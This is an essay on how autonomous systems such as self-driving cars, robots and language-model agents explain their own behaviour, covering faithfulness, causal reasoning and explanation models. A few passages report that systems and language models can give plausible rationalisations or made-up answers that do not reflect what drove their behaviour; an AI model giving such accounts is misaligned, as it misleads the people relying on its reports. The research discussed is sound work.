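# How autonomous systems explain themselves: models of the system, of its environment and of the listener

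## What a system needs to know to explain itself

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Delivery robots, driverless cars, planning software and agents built on large language models are examples. Because nobody dictates each step, people around such a system often cannot tell why it acted as it did, and since the 1970s researchers have tried to build systems that can explain themselves. Explainable AI, the best-known neighbouring field, mostly concerns machine-learning models, while self-explainability covers the whole system. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, define it as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. In their view, an add-on component may do the explaining as long as it counts as part of the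 larger system. A log file alone does not qualify, because the user still has to work out the reason from it.

### The parts of an explanation

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, uses the example of a navigation system to work out what an explanation consists of. The system plans the quickest way home, but its route leaves the motorway, follows a slower road and rejoins the motorway at the next junction. The odd detour is what needs explaining, which philosophers call the explanandum. The reason for it is an accident on the skipped stretch, which was reported to the system in a broadcast traffic message. An engineer could find that reason in the complete message log. The log is too long and too technical for an ordinary driver, so an accident symbol on the map is a better way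 to represent the same information.

The seminar's definition follows from this. A representation E of some information I is an explanation of X for a target group G if and only if processing E makes any representative member of G understand X. The word "representative" excludes atypical members, such as a driver who has never learned to read a map. A system is explainable, with respect to X and G, if some means M can produce such an E, and M may be the system itself, another program or a human expert. A system is therefore explainable only on certain matters and to certain people, and a message that none of those people understand is not an explanation.

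That last consequence is rather harsh, because people seldom understand a thing after one remark. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four definitions from the literature and settled on a less strict one, under which an explanation is information that *contributes* to the recipient's understanding of X, in a context and with a goal. The recipient can be a person or another system. The goal might be to gain a passenger's trust or to help a technician make a repair, and the same swerve can call for a different explanation in each case.

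Leue and colleagues also separate the system that explains from the system whose behaviour needs explaining. In their example, Bob tries to order a coffee from a smart machine, fails several times and gives up. Later, an app on his phone notifies him that the machine was still cleaning itself. The app explains the machine's behaviour at a different time and place from the failed order. They call a system self-explainable only when it explains its own behaviour.

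### Three sources for one answer

A passenger in a self-driving car asks why the car is leaving the motorway. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, give three possible answers: there is a traffic jam ahead, the car has reached its destination, or it needs fuel. All three fit what the passenger can see. They argue that to choose among these answers, the car needs a model of itself and its requirements, a model of its environment and an understanding of the person asking.

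The system model represents how the car itself works: its goals, rules, states, plans or learned policy. For the motorway question, it includes the destination, the rule that a low tank triggers a stop, and the route planner's preference for quicker roads. The software also needs an execution record, which is a log of the car's inputs, internal states and actions, written as it ran. If the tank is low and there is also a jam ahead, either would be a good reason to leave the motorway, and only the record shows which of them triggered the turn. Without the system model and the record, the software can only guess the most likely reason from the outside, as the passenger could.

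The environment model represents what is around the car, what causes what, and what the car assumes will happen. It records the jam and its position, and forecasts that the queue will still be there when the car arrives. Without this model, the car could only give an answer like "the planner found a better route", which is true of the software but doesn't help someone who wants to know about the road.

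This source matters most when the recipient cannot see what the system has picked up through its sensors or radio links. In an example from Blumreiter and colleagues, a driver has to stop before some roadworks, although they are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free. The controller that coordinates traffic at the obstacle has refused entry because another car is already coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass from the other side. The driver may not be able to see either vehicle yet.

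A passenger's mental model is what she actually believes about the car and its situation. The car has no access to this model and has at best an estimate of it, the recipient model, which may be wrong. A passenger who knows that the tank is low but hasn't heard about a traffic jam will assume the car is taking the exit to refuel, and will be puzzled when it drives past the filling station. With a decent recipient model, the software would tell her about the jam and add that the car will refuel later. Without one, it can give her all the information it has or pick a fact at random, which she may already know.

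*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) gives a household example of the problem. A user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry. The user thinks there is a cold one in the refrigerator. If they ask why the robot is going to the pantry, it helps to hear that their younger brother drank the cold one this morning, but not that the robot is fetching a drink from there. To select the helpful fact, the robot needs some estimate of what the user thinks the refrigerator contains.

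Of the three motorway answers, "there is a jam" depends mostly on the environment model, "we have arrived" on the car's goal, and "we need fuel" on its fuel gauge and a rule. A car with an accurate system model but outdated traffic data would therefore be trustworthy about fuel and much less so about jams. Anyone judging such a car has to assess each kind of answer separately.

### Faithful, accurate and plausible

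An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the system's behaviour, accurate if its statements about the world are true, and plausible if it sounds right to the recipient, whether or not it is faithful or accurate. Suppose a car left the motorway because its planner had received a report of a jam, which cleared ten minutes ago. If the car tells its passenger "There is a jam ahead", the explanation is faithful but no longer accurate. "The tank is nearly empty" is accurate but not faithful, because the fuel level played no part in the decision. "This is the exit for the airport" is plausible to a passenger who is going there and has just noticed a sign with an aeroplane on it, but it is neither faithful nor accurate, because the airport is two exits further on.

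- Faithful: "I left the motorway because there is a jam ahead." The report of a jam did cause the turn, but the road is clear.
- Accurate: "I left the motorway because the tank is nearly empty." The tank is nearly empty, but the car would have turned off with a full one.
- Plausible: "I left the motorway because this is the exit for the airport." The passenger nods, and the sentence is wrong about both the car and the road.

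The usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. "Accurately" refers here to the model's reasoning, so a faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu with an explicit warning that describing how a model decided is different from giving the right argument for the task.

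"I braked because I detected a person" can thus be entirely faithful when nobody was there, because the detector's output did cause the braking. The sentence misleads only because a listener will assume that there was a person to detect. The system could not have said "my detector mistook a shadow for a person" at the time, because software able to identify the mistake then would not have braked. Only later evidence, or evidence from someone else, can correct the explanation.

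Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a crash in October 2023 in which a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of one of the company's driverless cars. The car braked hard, struck the person and stopped. Its software then wrongly classed the impact as a lateral collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic, which pulled the person forward. A faithful explanation from the car would have been roughly "I pulled over because of a collision from the side". That explanation would have been wrong about what happened on the street, but it would have identified the defect in the software. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 units and changed it so that a car in that situation would stay where it was.

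The case weighs against a stricter definition that Leue and colleagues propose, under which information is an explanation only if it is *provably correct* and measurably helps the recipient. They regard explanations based on false information as undesirable, which seems right for a passenger deciding whether to trust the car. But the definition would exclude the sentence an accident investigator most needs. It would also be hard to satisfy, as they partly concede. They think provably correct models of a system are achievable, but they see a problem with a fully correct model of its context, because every such model idealises. The looser definition, with separate checks for faithfulness and accuracy, is probably more useful to someone building or testing a system. Jacovi and Goldberg make a related point about testing, that one should be able to explain a model's wrong decisions just as well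 as its right ones.

Plausibility calls for the most caution because it is the only one of the three properties that a recipient can judge unaided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Blumreiter and colleagues describe systems that deliberately aim for plausibility by producing "rationalisations", reasons a human would give in a similar situation, which need not match the actual decision process. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, find the same mismatch in large language models, which can give a faithful account of how they reached a wrong answer, or a convincing one that leaves out what actually influenced them.

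People lose confidence in a system when they can see that its explanation is wrong. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives in three versions. In one the car's explanation was right, in another it described the manoeuvre correctly but gave a wrong reason, and in the last it got both the manoeuvre and the reason wrong. Although the driving was identical, wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving ability and their comfort in relying on it, and more serious errors lowered both further. The videos were short and the sample was young (the mean age was under 24), so the size of the effect in a real car is unknown. The viewers could also see the road, whereas a passenger told about a jam five kilometres ahead can't check the explanation, so a wrong reason may not lower their confidence in the car.

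### From rule traces to a general design

The first programs to explain their reasoning were expert systems, which applied rules elicited from human specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, argues that people accept advice more readily from a program that can explain its actions. MYCIN, a medical adviser from the 1970s, explained itself by keeping a trace of the rules it used. Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) recounts that when MYCIN asked for a fact, the user could type WHY to see the chain of rules behind the request, or type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. William Clancey found the limits of this method when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. One rule advised against tetracycline for children under seven but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours their teeth. Clancey's *The Epistemology of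 a Rule-Based Expert System* traces such rules to models of disease that the rules leave unstated. Southwick writes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations". Later programs included the missing knowledge. XPLAIN generated the advice-giving program from a causal model of the subject and recorded each step, so it could justify a rule as well as cite it. Another program, BLAH, tracked what the user already believed and left that out of its explanations. By 1991 there were early forms of all three models, of the system, its environment and the listener, but in programs that gave advice and did not have to act in a changing world.

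Blumreiter and colleagues brought the pieces together in 2019 for machines that do act. Their design, MAB-EX, adapts a control loop that IBM had proposed for software that adjusts itself, and it has four phases:

- Monitor: collect sensor data, the controller's commands and, where possible, the recipient's reactions.
- Analyse: detect that an explanation is due, because someone has asked or because the behaviour is out of the ordinary.
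- Build: find the causes of the behaviour in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions.
- Explain: turn the result into words, pictures or data that suit the recipient.

Schwammberger and Klös (2022) explain in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* that keeping the last two phases separate allows one set of causes to be used in explanations for different people in different situations. A further component updates the models when something happens that they do not cover, such as an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather, so the system can still explain the event, though perhaps late. The recipient model in this design mainly stores preferences about format and detail. Sakai and Nagai want it to do more. Their robot needs states and actions that people can interpret, an estimate of how the user would plan the task, a way to select the information that closes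 the gap between the two plans (called model reconciliation in planning research), and a means of presenting it. They assume in a footnote that the robot already has a model of its environment, which is a strong assumption in a home, where people often move things or use them up. Working systems remain scarce. Of the 105 studies that Beyer and colleagues reviewed, 24 met their definition of self-explainability, many of those were mainly conceptual, and MAB-EX itself existed only as a partial prototype.

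## Matching the question to a source

A builder's first decision is which questions the system will have to answer, because that determines what it must record and which models it needs. Most research on explainable robots concentrates on "why". In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, while 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done and 12.6% were about what else it could do. Participants rated how important each answer was to them, and the highest ratings went to questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", which made up only 6.1% of the total. Why-questions had the second-lowest ratings.

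A robot that can only justify its past actions would therefore leave most questions unanswered, including the ones people rated highest. However, most of the robots in the study were working properly, and "why" questions may matter more to someone whose robot has just made a mistake.

### What each kind of question needs

"What are you doing?" is the easiest question. To answer it, the system needs its current goal and action, or its execution record if the question is about the past. Some what-questions are about the surroundings and need the environment model, such as "What items do we have to make a meal?" The execution record can also be incomplete. One participant wanted to ask a cooking robot whether it had checked the smoke alarm first. If the robot never logs such checks, a missing entry doesn't show that it skipped this one. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without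 the relevant logs may make up an answer.

A "how" question can be about the steps in a task or the way the machine works. "How did you clean the window?" is about the steps, which are in the record or the plan. "How do you see the objects around you?" is about the way the machine works, which only the system model describes.

To answer "What will you do next?", a system needs its current plan and usually a forecast from its environment model, because the plan may depend on a door being open or a person being out of the way.

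Answering "Why did you do that?" requires a record of the goal, the belief and the rule behind the action, and a system model to interpret them. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. As it heads for waypoint B, its sensors indicate an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, it can answer from the stored sensor reading, the belief that something was in the way and the change of plan. A safety inspector then asks why the rover *can't* go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. The rover has never tried, so there is no log entry. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a dry run, in which the software puts the instruction through its normal decision process without moving the rover, and reports what ruled it out. They had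 not yet built the system, but the idea is attractive for inspectors, who could test a safety rule without sending the rover near a drum.

"Why didn't you do something else?" is similarly hard to answer. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, points out that software can track which components chose an action, but to explain why an action never happened, it must either have recorded the alternatives or go back and explore how the alternative could have been chosen. Waypoint B is an easy case because the rover was already heading there. If the system never considered the alternative, the correct answer is that it didn't, but many systems will have no record showing this.

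Winikoff explains that someone who asks "why this and not that?" supplies the outcomes and wants to know what made the difference, while someone who asks "what if?" supplies the difference and wants to know the outcome.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) showed in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* why a log alone isn't enough to answer "what if" questions. He sorts questions into three levels, and answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

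- Association, or seeing: P(y | x) is the probability of y, given that we observe x.
- Intervention, or doing: P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y, given that we set X to x ourselves and then observe z.
- Counterfactual, or imagining: P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened if X had been x, given that X was really x′ and the outcome was really y′.

A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a car's log covers 1,000 minutes of driving, 200 of them in rain. The wipers were on for 190 of the rainy minutes and 10 of the dry ones. The car drove slowly 90% of the time in rain and 10% in dry weather, whether or not the wipers were on. How likely is the car to drive slowly with the wipers off?

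- Association: the wipers were off for 800 minutes, and the car was slow in 88 of them, or 11%.
- Intervention: if someone disconnects the wipers, it still rains as often as before, so the car is slow 26% of the time.
- Counterfactual: take a minute in which the wipers were on and the car was slow. With the wipers off it would still have been slow, with a probability of 100%, because the wipers don't affect the speed.

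The car was slow 86% of the time when its wipers were on. A program that answers "what if" questions by looking up similar log entries would therefore predict that switching the wipers off makes the car much faster.

Pearl gives a formula for the intervention in a case like this one, where a third variable Z (here, the weather) affects both X and Y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula averages the chance of slow driving with the wipers off across the kinds of weather, weighted by how common each kind is, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. All of these numbers come from the log, but the formula is valid only if nothing except the weather influences both the wipers and the speed, and that assumption has to come from a causal model. If the log didn't include the weather, the formula couldn't be used, however long the log was.

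The counterfactual needs the stronger assumption that the wipers made no difference in that particular minute. Averages can't establish this, because the wipers might slow the car in some minutes and speed it up in as many others. An engineer who knows that the speed controller has no input from the wipers can rule that out, and so can software with a good system model.

Pearl notes that we can't take patients who have had a drug and run the experiment again without it. With software, we can often go back to a saved state, change one thing and run it again. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies this idea to a driving model in a simulator, removing one object at a time from the scene and measuring how the driving changes.

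Returning a system to exactly the state it was in earlier is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one unchanged. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Once the snapshots included it, all 24 matched. Comparing two restored copies would not have exposed the fault, because they always agreed with each other, and neither would checking the final score, which never changed. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such an error would alter a real agent's behaviour.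 It does suggest that anyone who relies on re-runs should first check an unchanged re-run against the original.

Researchers disagree about which everyday questions belong to which level. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) matches "what" to association, "how" and "what if" to intervention, and "why" to counterfactuals. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, put a robot's "What am I doing?" and "Why am I going to do it?" at the level of intervention, and reserve the counterfactual level for questions such as "Why did I do this instead of that?". Asking whether the answer depends on something that didn't happen is more useful than going by the question word, which is probably a poor guide. If the answer does depend on something that didn't happen, the record is not enough to provide it.

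However, a re-run can't replace the record. If the car on the motorway has a low tank as well as a jam ahead, a re-run without the jam shows it leaving anyway, to refuel. Someone who had only the re-run might conclude that the jam was irrelevant, even if it triggered the turn. The car needs the record to answer "Why did you leave?" and the re-run to answer "Would you have stayed on if the road had been clear?"

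### Noticing that an explanation is due

People often don't ask a system to explain itself. Stange and Kopp (2023), in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, report that participants in one of their studies hesitated to ask a social robot for explanations even though the experimenters had told them to. A self-explaining system therefore needs a way to detect when an explanation is needed, which it can do by monitoring either its own behaviour or the person.

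*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* (Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, 2023) describes the first approach, in which software monitors the system and its environment for anomalies as it runs. Some evidence suggests that surprising behaviour is a sensible trigger for an explanation. Stange and Kopp showed 97 people videos of six surprising robot behaviours, each with a spoken explanation. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was already clearest, and they improved viewers' opinions of three of the four behaviours they had considered undesirable.

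A monitor detects what is unusual for the system, which may not be what surprises the person. The car that stopped at the roadworks was behaving normally for the system, but its driver was puzzled. A monitor that relies on the car's perception also repeats its mistakes, so it would have wrongly reported the Cruise crash as a collision from the side.

Watching the person can also fail, because some needs for explanation rarely show in behaviour. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, asked 66 people when they had last needed an explanation from everyday software, and what they were doing at the time. The answers yielded 17 behavioural signs, such as cancelling an action or clicking repeatedly on something that doesn't respond. The most common was going back and forth between screens. A detectable sign accompanied 82 of the 99 needs about how to operate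 the software, but only one of the 11 about privacy and security. Someone who wonders what a program does with their data may well carry on using it as usual. These findings rely on people's memories, and nobody has yet tested how well the signs predict a need.

Faces, eyes and heart rates aren't reliable enough yet either. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) warns that the same gaze pattern can mean confusion, checking, familiarity or tiredness, and recommends that an assistant treat its reading as a guess and confirm it with the user. But the user's answer can mislead too, because people who are offered an explanation tend to accept it whether they need it or not. Deters and colleagues, following earlier work, call this the "why-not mentality", since accepting seems to have no downside. Detecting robot errors from people's reactions is still at the research stage. Nine teams signed up for a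 competition on it, the *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), and three submitted valid models, each of which beat the organisers' baseline on at least one task.

Explaining everything isn't a safe fallback. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reviews studies in which continuous explanations overloaded drivers, and passengers preferred explanations only in risky situations. A cautious design would first explain events that software can identify fairly reliably, such as a request for the driver to take over, a sensor failure or a change of route, and give people an easy way to ask about the rest. Buiten and colleagues suggest varying the content with the timing, with a full explanation before a planned handover, a very short one during emergency braking, and a detailed reconstruction after an accident.

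### "Why didn't you stop?"

Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator has the video and asks the car's software why it didn't stop. The car has three components:

- Sensing and control recognises obstacles, and operates the steering and brakes.
- A set of rules deals with common situations and decides on lane changes.
- A planner takes over in unusual situations. It treats harm to pedestrians as the worst outcome, then damage to vehicles with people in them, then damage to empty vehicles and property.

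Each component has its own recorder and its own explainer, because a method that explains rules will not explain image recognition. The investigator uses a single interface, which has to determine where to send the question. This is simple for an ordinary action if the software tags each action with the component that chose it. "Not stopping" has no tag because it wasn't an action, so the interface can send the question to all three explainers, and each can return an answer if it has relevant information.

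The partial answers form a chain. Sensing and control detected an obstacle but rejected stopping because a car was close behind, so it checked the rules for a lane change. The rules did not allow one because of the traffic alongside, so they called the planner. The planner selected slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option.

The interface joins these into one sentence: the car couldn't stop because another was close behind, *and* it had no alternative manoeuvre. Because the two halves are joined by "and", the investigator can select the second and ask about it alone. Each part of the answer also includes a reference to any other component it relied on. The planner had protected the cars behind and beside the vehicle because output from image recognition indicated that the obstacle was not a person, so the investigator's next question goes to image recognition. The software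 had not recognised the pedestrian as human because the packages they were carrying hid too much of their body.

The first answer was faithful, but it directed attention to the traffic. The defect emerged only after several more questions. The planner made the fatal choice, but it had applied its priorities correctly. The investigator already knew from the video that the obstacle was a person. The explainer can rerun the component on the stored image and on altered versions to see whether the label changes when the packages are removed.

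That would show why the label was wrong, but not that the label caused the collision. The car might have been unable to stop even for a pedestrian it had recognised. To find out, someone has to re-run the whole episode with the correct label. *ROCAS* (2024) takes this approach, replaying accidents in a simulator while changing the objects on the road and the software's settings. *ACAV* (2024) works from recordings instead. In accidents with planted faults, it found about 96% of those in the prediction module and 83% of those in the planner, with no false alarms for either. It treats an event that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause, which is risky. In Winikoff's case, the car behind could have been there for minutes, and the wrong label for only a second or two.

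Teams of language-model agents present the same problem, with a log of messages in place of a recorder. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a language model reads the log and names the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task, without correcting that step and rerunning the task. *DoVer* (2025) cites accuracy below 10% for leading models of the time at finding that step, and argues that in some failures it is unclear which single step to blame. Newer models may well read logs better, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection would still hold, because a finished transcript doesn't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the suspect step and measures how the outcomes shift, though its validation so far is on synthetic cases.

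A court would also have questions that no component can answer. Buiten and colleagues list questions about how often and in what situations the whole fleet fails, how the producer developed the system, and what it told users before and during the drive. A manufacturer has to keep records of these things outside the car.

### Models made by hand or learned from data

Somebody also has to produce the models behind these answers. *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akbari and Drechsler, 2026) compares models that designers write by hand with models that software learns from logs, measurements and simulations. It discusses seven published methods for cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls physical processes.

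Hand-built models are dependable in the situations their designers foresaw but fail outside them, typically because the model is incomplete or wrong. In one example, experts specify which events in an electricity grid cause which others, but the method doesn't account for causal loops, so it would have difficulty with two faults that make each other worse. However, explanations from hand-built models can be traced back to a rule or requirement, so Akbari and Drechsler recommend this approach for safety-critical and heavily regulated systems.

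Learned models suit complicated designs that keep changing. They fail when they pick up noise or coincidences in the data, and they are weakest in rare cases. In one example, a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, shows which conditions affect a forklift's laser-based positioning. The tree was easy to follow, but it was trained on a small dataset. Another model sorts anomalies in simulated driving into a few classes, each with a ready-made sentence. A new kind of anomaly would presumably get a sentence meant for something else.

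The weakness in rare cases is serious because accidents and odd behaviour are what people most need explained. Akbari and Drechsler note that learned explanations are also hard to validate causally. A tree trained only on logs contains associations, like the one between the wipers and slow driving. Their hybrid example, CIRCE, partly avoids this problem by running simulations around the event and training a small tree on the results. However, it needs a simulator that models the system accurately, and it can become unstable when the alternatives are rare.

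Akbari and Drechsler based their ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and they say that the field still lacks comparisons of how long the methods take, how large their explanations are and how much users trust them. For now, it is reasonable to write the safety rules and decision logic by hand, since designers already know them, and to learn the parts nobody can specify, such as how dust or glare affects a sensor.

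| Question | Source needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? What did you do? | Current state or execution record; environment model for facts about the surroundings | Treating a missing log entry as proof that nothing happened |
| How did you do it? How do you work? | Record or plan for the steps; system model for the workings | Describing the intended design as if it were what happened this time |
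| Why did you do that? | Record of the goal, belief and rule, read with the system model | Giving a reason that fits the situation but played no part |
| Why not something else? | Recorded alternatives, or a re-run of the decision | Inventing grounds for rejecting an option the system never considered |
| Why can't you do that? | Dry run of the decision process | Searching the log for an attempt that never took place |
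| What if things were different? | System and environment models that can run under changed conditions | Looking up similar cases in the log |
| What will you do next? | Current plan and a forecast from the environment model | Presenting the plan as a certainty |
| Why did the accident happen? | Records from every component, then a re-run with the suspected cause changed | Stopping at the first component's answer |

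## Explaining from design models and execution records

When a designer writes a system's rules by hand, the rules form a readable model that software can use to answer questions about the system's behaviour. How much it can answer depends on the form of the model. Blumreiter and colleagues worked through two forms for the car at the roadworks, so that example is useful for comparing them.

### A refusal at the roadworks

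Every car that approaches the narrow section registers with an obstacle controller, which replies with permission to enter or an instruction to stop. When the instruction is to stop, the driver wants to know why.

One way to find the reason is to use a cause tree. Its root is the puzzling event, "the vehicle stops", and the branches below it are possible reasons, which become more detailed further down. Each reason comes with a ready-made sentence and a condition that the software can check. The software starts at the root, drops every branch whose condition is false, and follows the others down. Here two conditions are true: a car is coming through from the other side, and a priority vehicle has registered. The software can stop near the top of the tree for a driver, or continue down for an engineer who wants the details.

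Such a tree is easy to add to an existing system because it only needs to read a few variables. But someone who knows the system well has to anticipate every event and reason. A tree also describes particular moments, so it can't be used to answer questions about a sequence of events or the future, such as "When will I be able to go?" And a true condition shows only that a reason is possible. Suppose the controller sometimes stops a car in fairness to others that have waited longer. If a car that has waited longer is present, the tree would include fairness as a reason even if fairness had no influence on this refusal.

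The alternative is a set of executable scenarios. These are short programs, each of which describes one rule about the messages between cars, sensors and the controller. A scenario can request a message or forbid it. Several scenarios run at once, and an engine chooses messages that satisfy all of them. At the roadworks, this happens:

1. The car's sensor detects the obstacle, and a scenario makes the car register with the controller.
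2. The registration activates three more scenarios. One requests permission to enter, which is the default. Another requests a refusal, and forbids permission, if a car is coming the other way. The last requests a refusal, and forbids permission, if a priority vehicle has registered.
3. Both conditions are true, so the engine sends the refusal, which cancels the default.
4. The designers have attached a reason to each request. The software joins the reasons from the two scenarios that requested the refusal, and the driver reads that other cars are passing the obstacle and that a priority vehicle has registered.

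If the driver then asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the software searches the earlier states for the moment when that condition became true. It finds the message an emergency vehicle sent to announce itself. The software could also run the scenarios forwards to estimate when the driver can go, but the estimate depends on what the designers assumed about other traffic. Blumreiter and colleagues only sketch this approach, and they leave open how to explain why an event did *not* happen.

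Scenarios take more work to write than a tree. Their biggest advantage is that they can also serve as the control program. In that case, the request in the explanation is the same one that stopped the car. If the scenarios run only in a separate explanation layer, they are a second description of the controller and can stop matching it, just as a tree can.

### Extracting the tree from a verified model

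Engineers often have a formal model already, because they used one to specify the system and prove it safe. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös propose extracting the cause tree from that model. Their example is a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. A transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the system can take that transition. It usually also has actions that the system then performs.

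The automaton controls a self-driving car that wants to turn left at a junction. It has four states: far away, crossing ahead, manoeuvre pending and on the crossing. When the car approaches the junction, it broadcasts its priority, which starts at zero and rises the longer it waits. If another car's priority is at least as high, or their paths would collide, the car goes back to the initial state. Otherwise it waits for a fixed time and moves on to "manoeuvre pending". From there it aborts the turn only if a car arrives with a much higher priority, that is, if

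p_c ≥ p_E + s

where p_E is the car's own priority, p_c is the other car's, and s is a fixed margin.

To extract the tree, software links each action to the guard in front of it and to any condition attached to the state before it. It then searches backwards for every path that leads to the action. The result covers everything in the automaton, which is far too much for a passenger, so Schwammberger and Klös reduce and reword it in four steps:

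- Purpose: they remove what has nothing to do with the topic. If the topic is the car's visible behaviour, the internal counters of started and aborted turns can go.
- Type of recipient: for a passenger they also remove the priority broadcast, the internal preparation and the end of the turn. Only the reasons for starting or aborting a turn are left.
- Wording: an expert adds phrases that a passenger can understand. A clock condition becomes "manoeuvre time exceeded", and the margin s becomes the rule that emergency vehicles have right of way.
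- Individual: while the system is in use, it adds or hides details as a particular person asks for them.

A version for engineers might keep the counters and would need less rewording. Each step removes whole branches or adds text, so the remaining reasons are still the guards from the verified model.

The wording step is the riskiest, because an explanation can name the right guard and still be inaccurate. The guard only compares two numbers, and an ordinary car's priority rises as it waits. Unless the designers cap that priority, a car that has waited long enough could also exceed the margin, and the passenger would hear about an emergency vehicle that doesn't exist.

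The method also assumes that the automaton contains every possible behaviour and describes each one correctly. The system cannot explain behaviours that are missing from the automaton. Errors in the automaton lead to faulty explanations, though Schwammberger and Klös point out that these can help engineers find the errors. They had not implemented the process when they published it.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

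Some systems need no separate explanation model because their programs already contain the reasons for their actions. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents explicitly represent their goals, their beliefs about the world, and a library of plans with conditions for using each one. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to. People explain the behaviour of other people and robots in similar terms. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a review of 62 papers, that users who get no explanation make up their own, which may be wrong.

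Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how to read the reasons off a goal-plan tree, which has the main goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom. In his example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

- The kitchen has poor but free coffee, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.
- Ann's office has decent free coffee, but Ann has to be there.
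- The shop has good coffee, which costs money.

The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has enough money for the shop. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" If the action isn't in the execution record, the answer is simply "I didn't". Otherwise the algorithm climbs from the action to the top of the tree and collects six reasons:

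- One goal: the agent wanted kitchen coffee. The algorithm leaves out "I wanted coffee", because it is less informative.
- Three beliefs: the agent had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office.
- Two preferences: the agent would rather use its own card than a colleague's, and would rather have kitchen coffee than shop coffee.

If the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two reasons are left: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The algorithm drops whatever the two options share, such as the choice of the kitchen. Winikoff tested how much this shortens explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical length of the contrastive explanation hardly grew.

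The algorithm infers preferences from the choice itself, treating any available option the agent didn't take as one it liked less. This inference can be wrong. In Gwendolen, the BDI language that Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) use in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, agents by default take the first suitable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. For such an agent, "I prefer kitchen coffee" would sound plausible but reflect only the order of the plans in the code. Winikoff's trees have a separate label for options that an agent tries in a fixed order, so builders can avoid this mistake by labelling the choice correctly.

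Some of these reasons are more useful than others. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities about a kitchen robot that does unexpected things. For example, when told to put the used cups in the dishwasher, it drives to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Explanations that gave the key circumstances, such as the closed dishwasher door, scored 4.38 on a five-point scale of usefulness. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88 and long lists of its intentions 3.34. The high-level goal alone scored 1.59, presumably because the user had set that goal.

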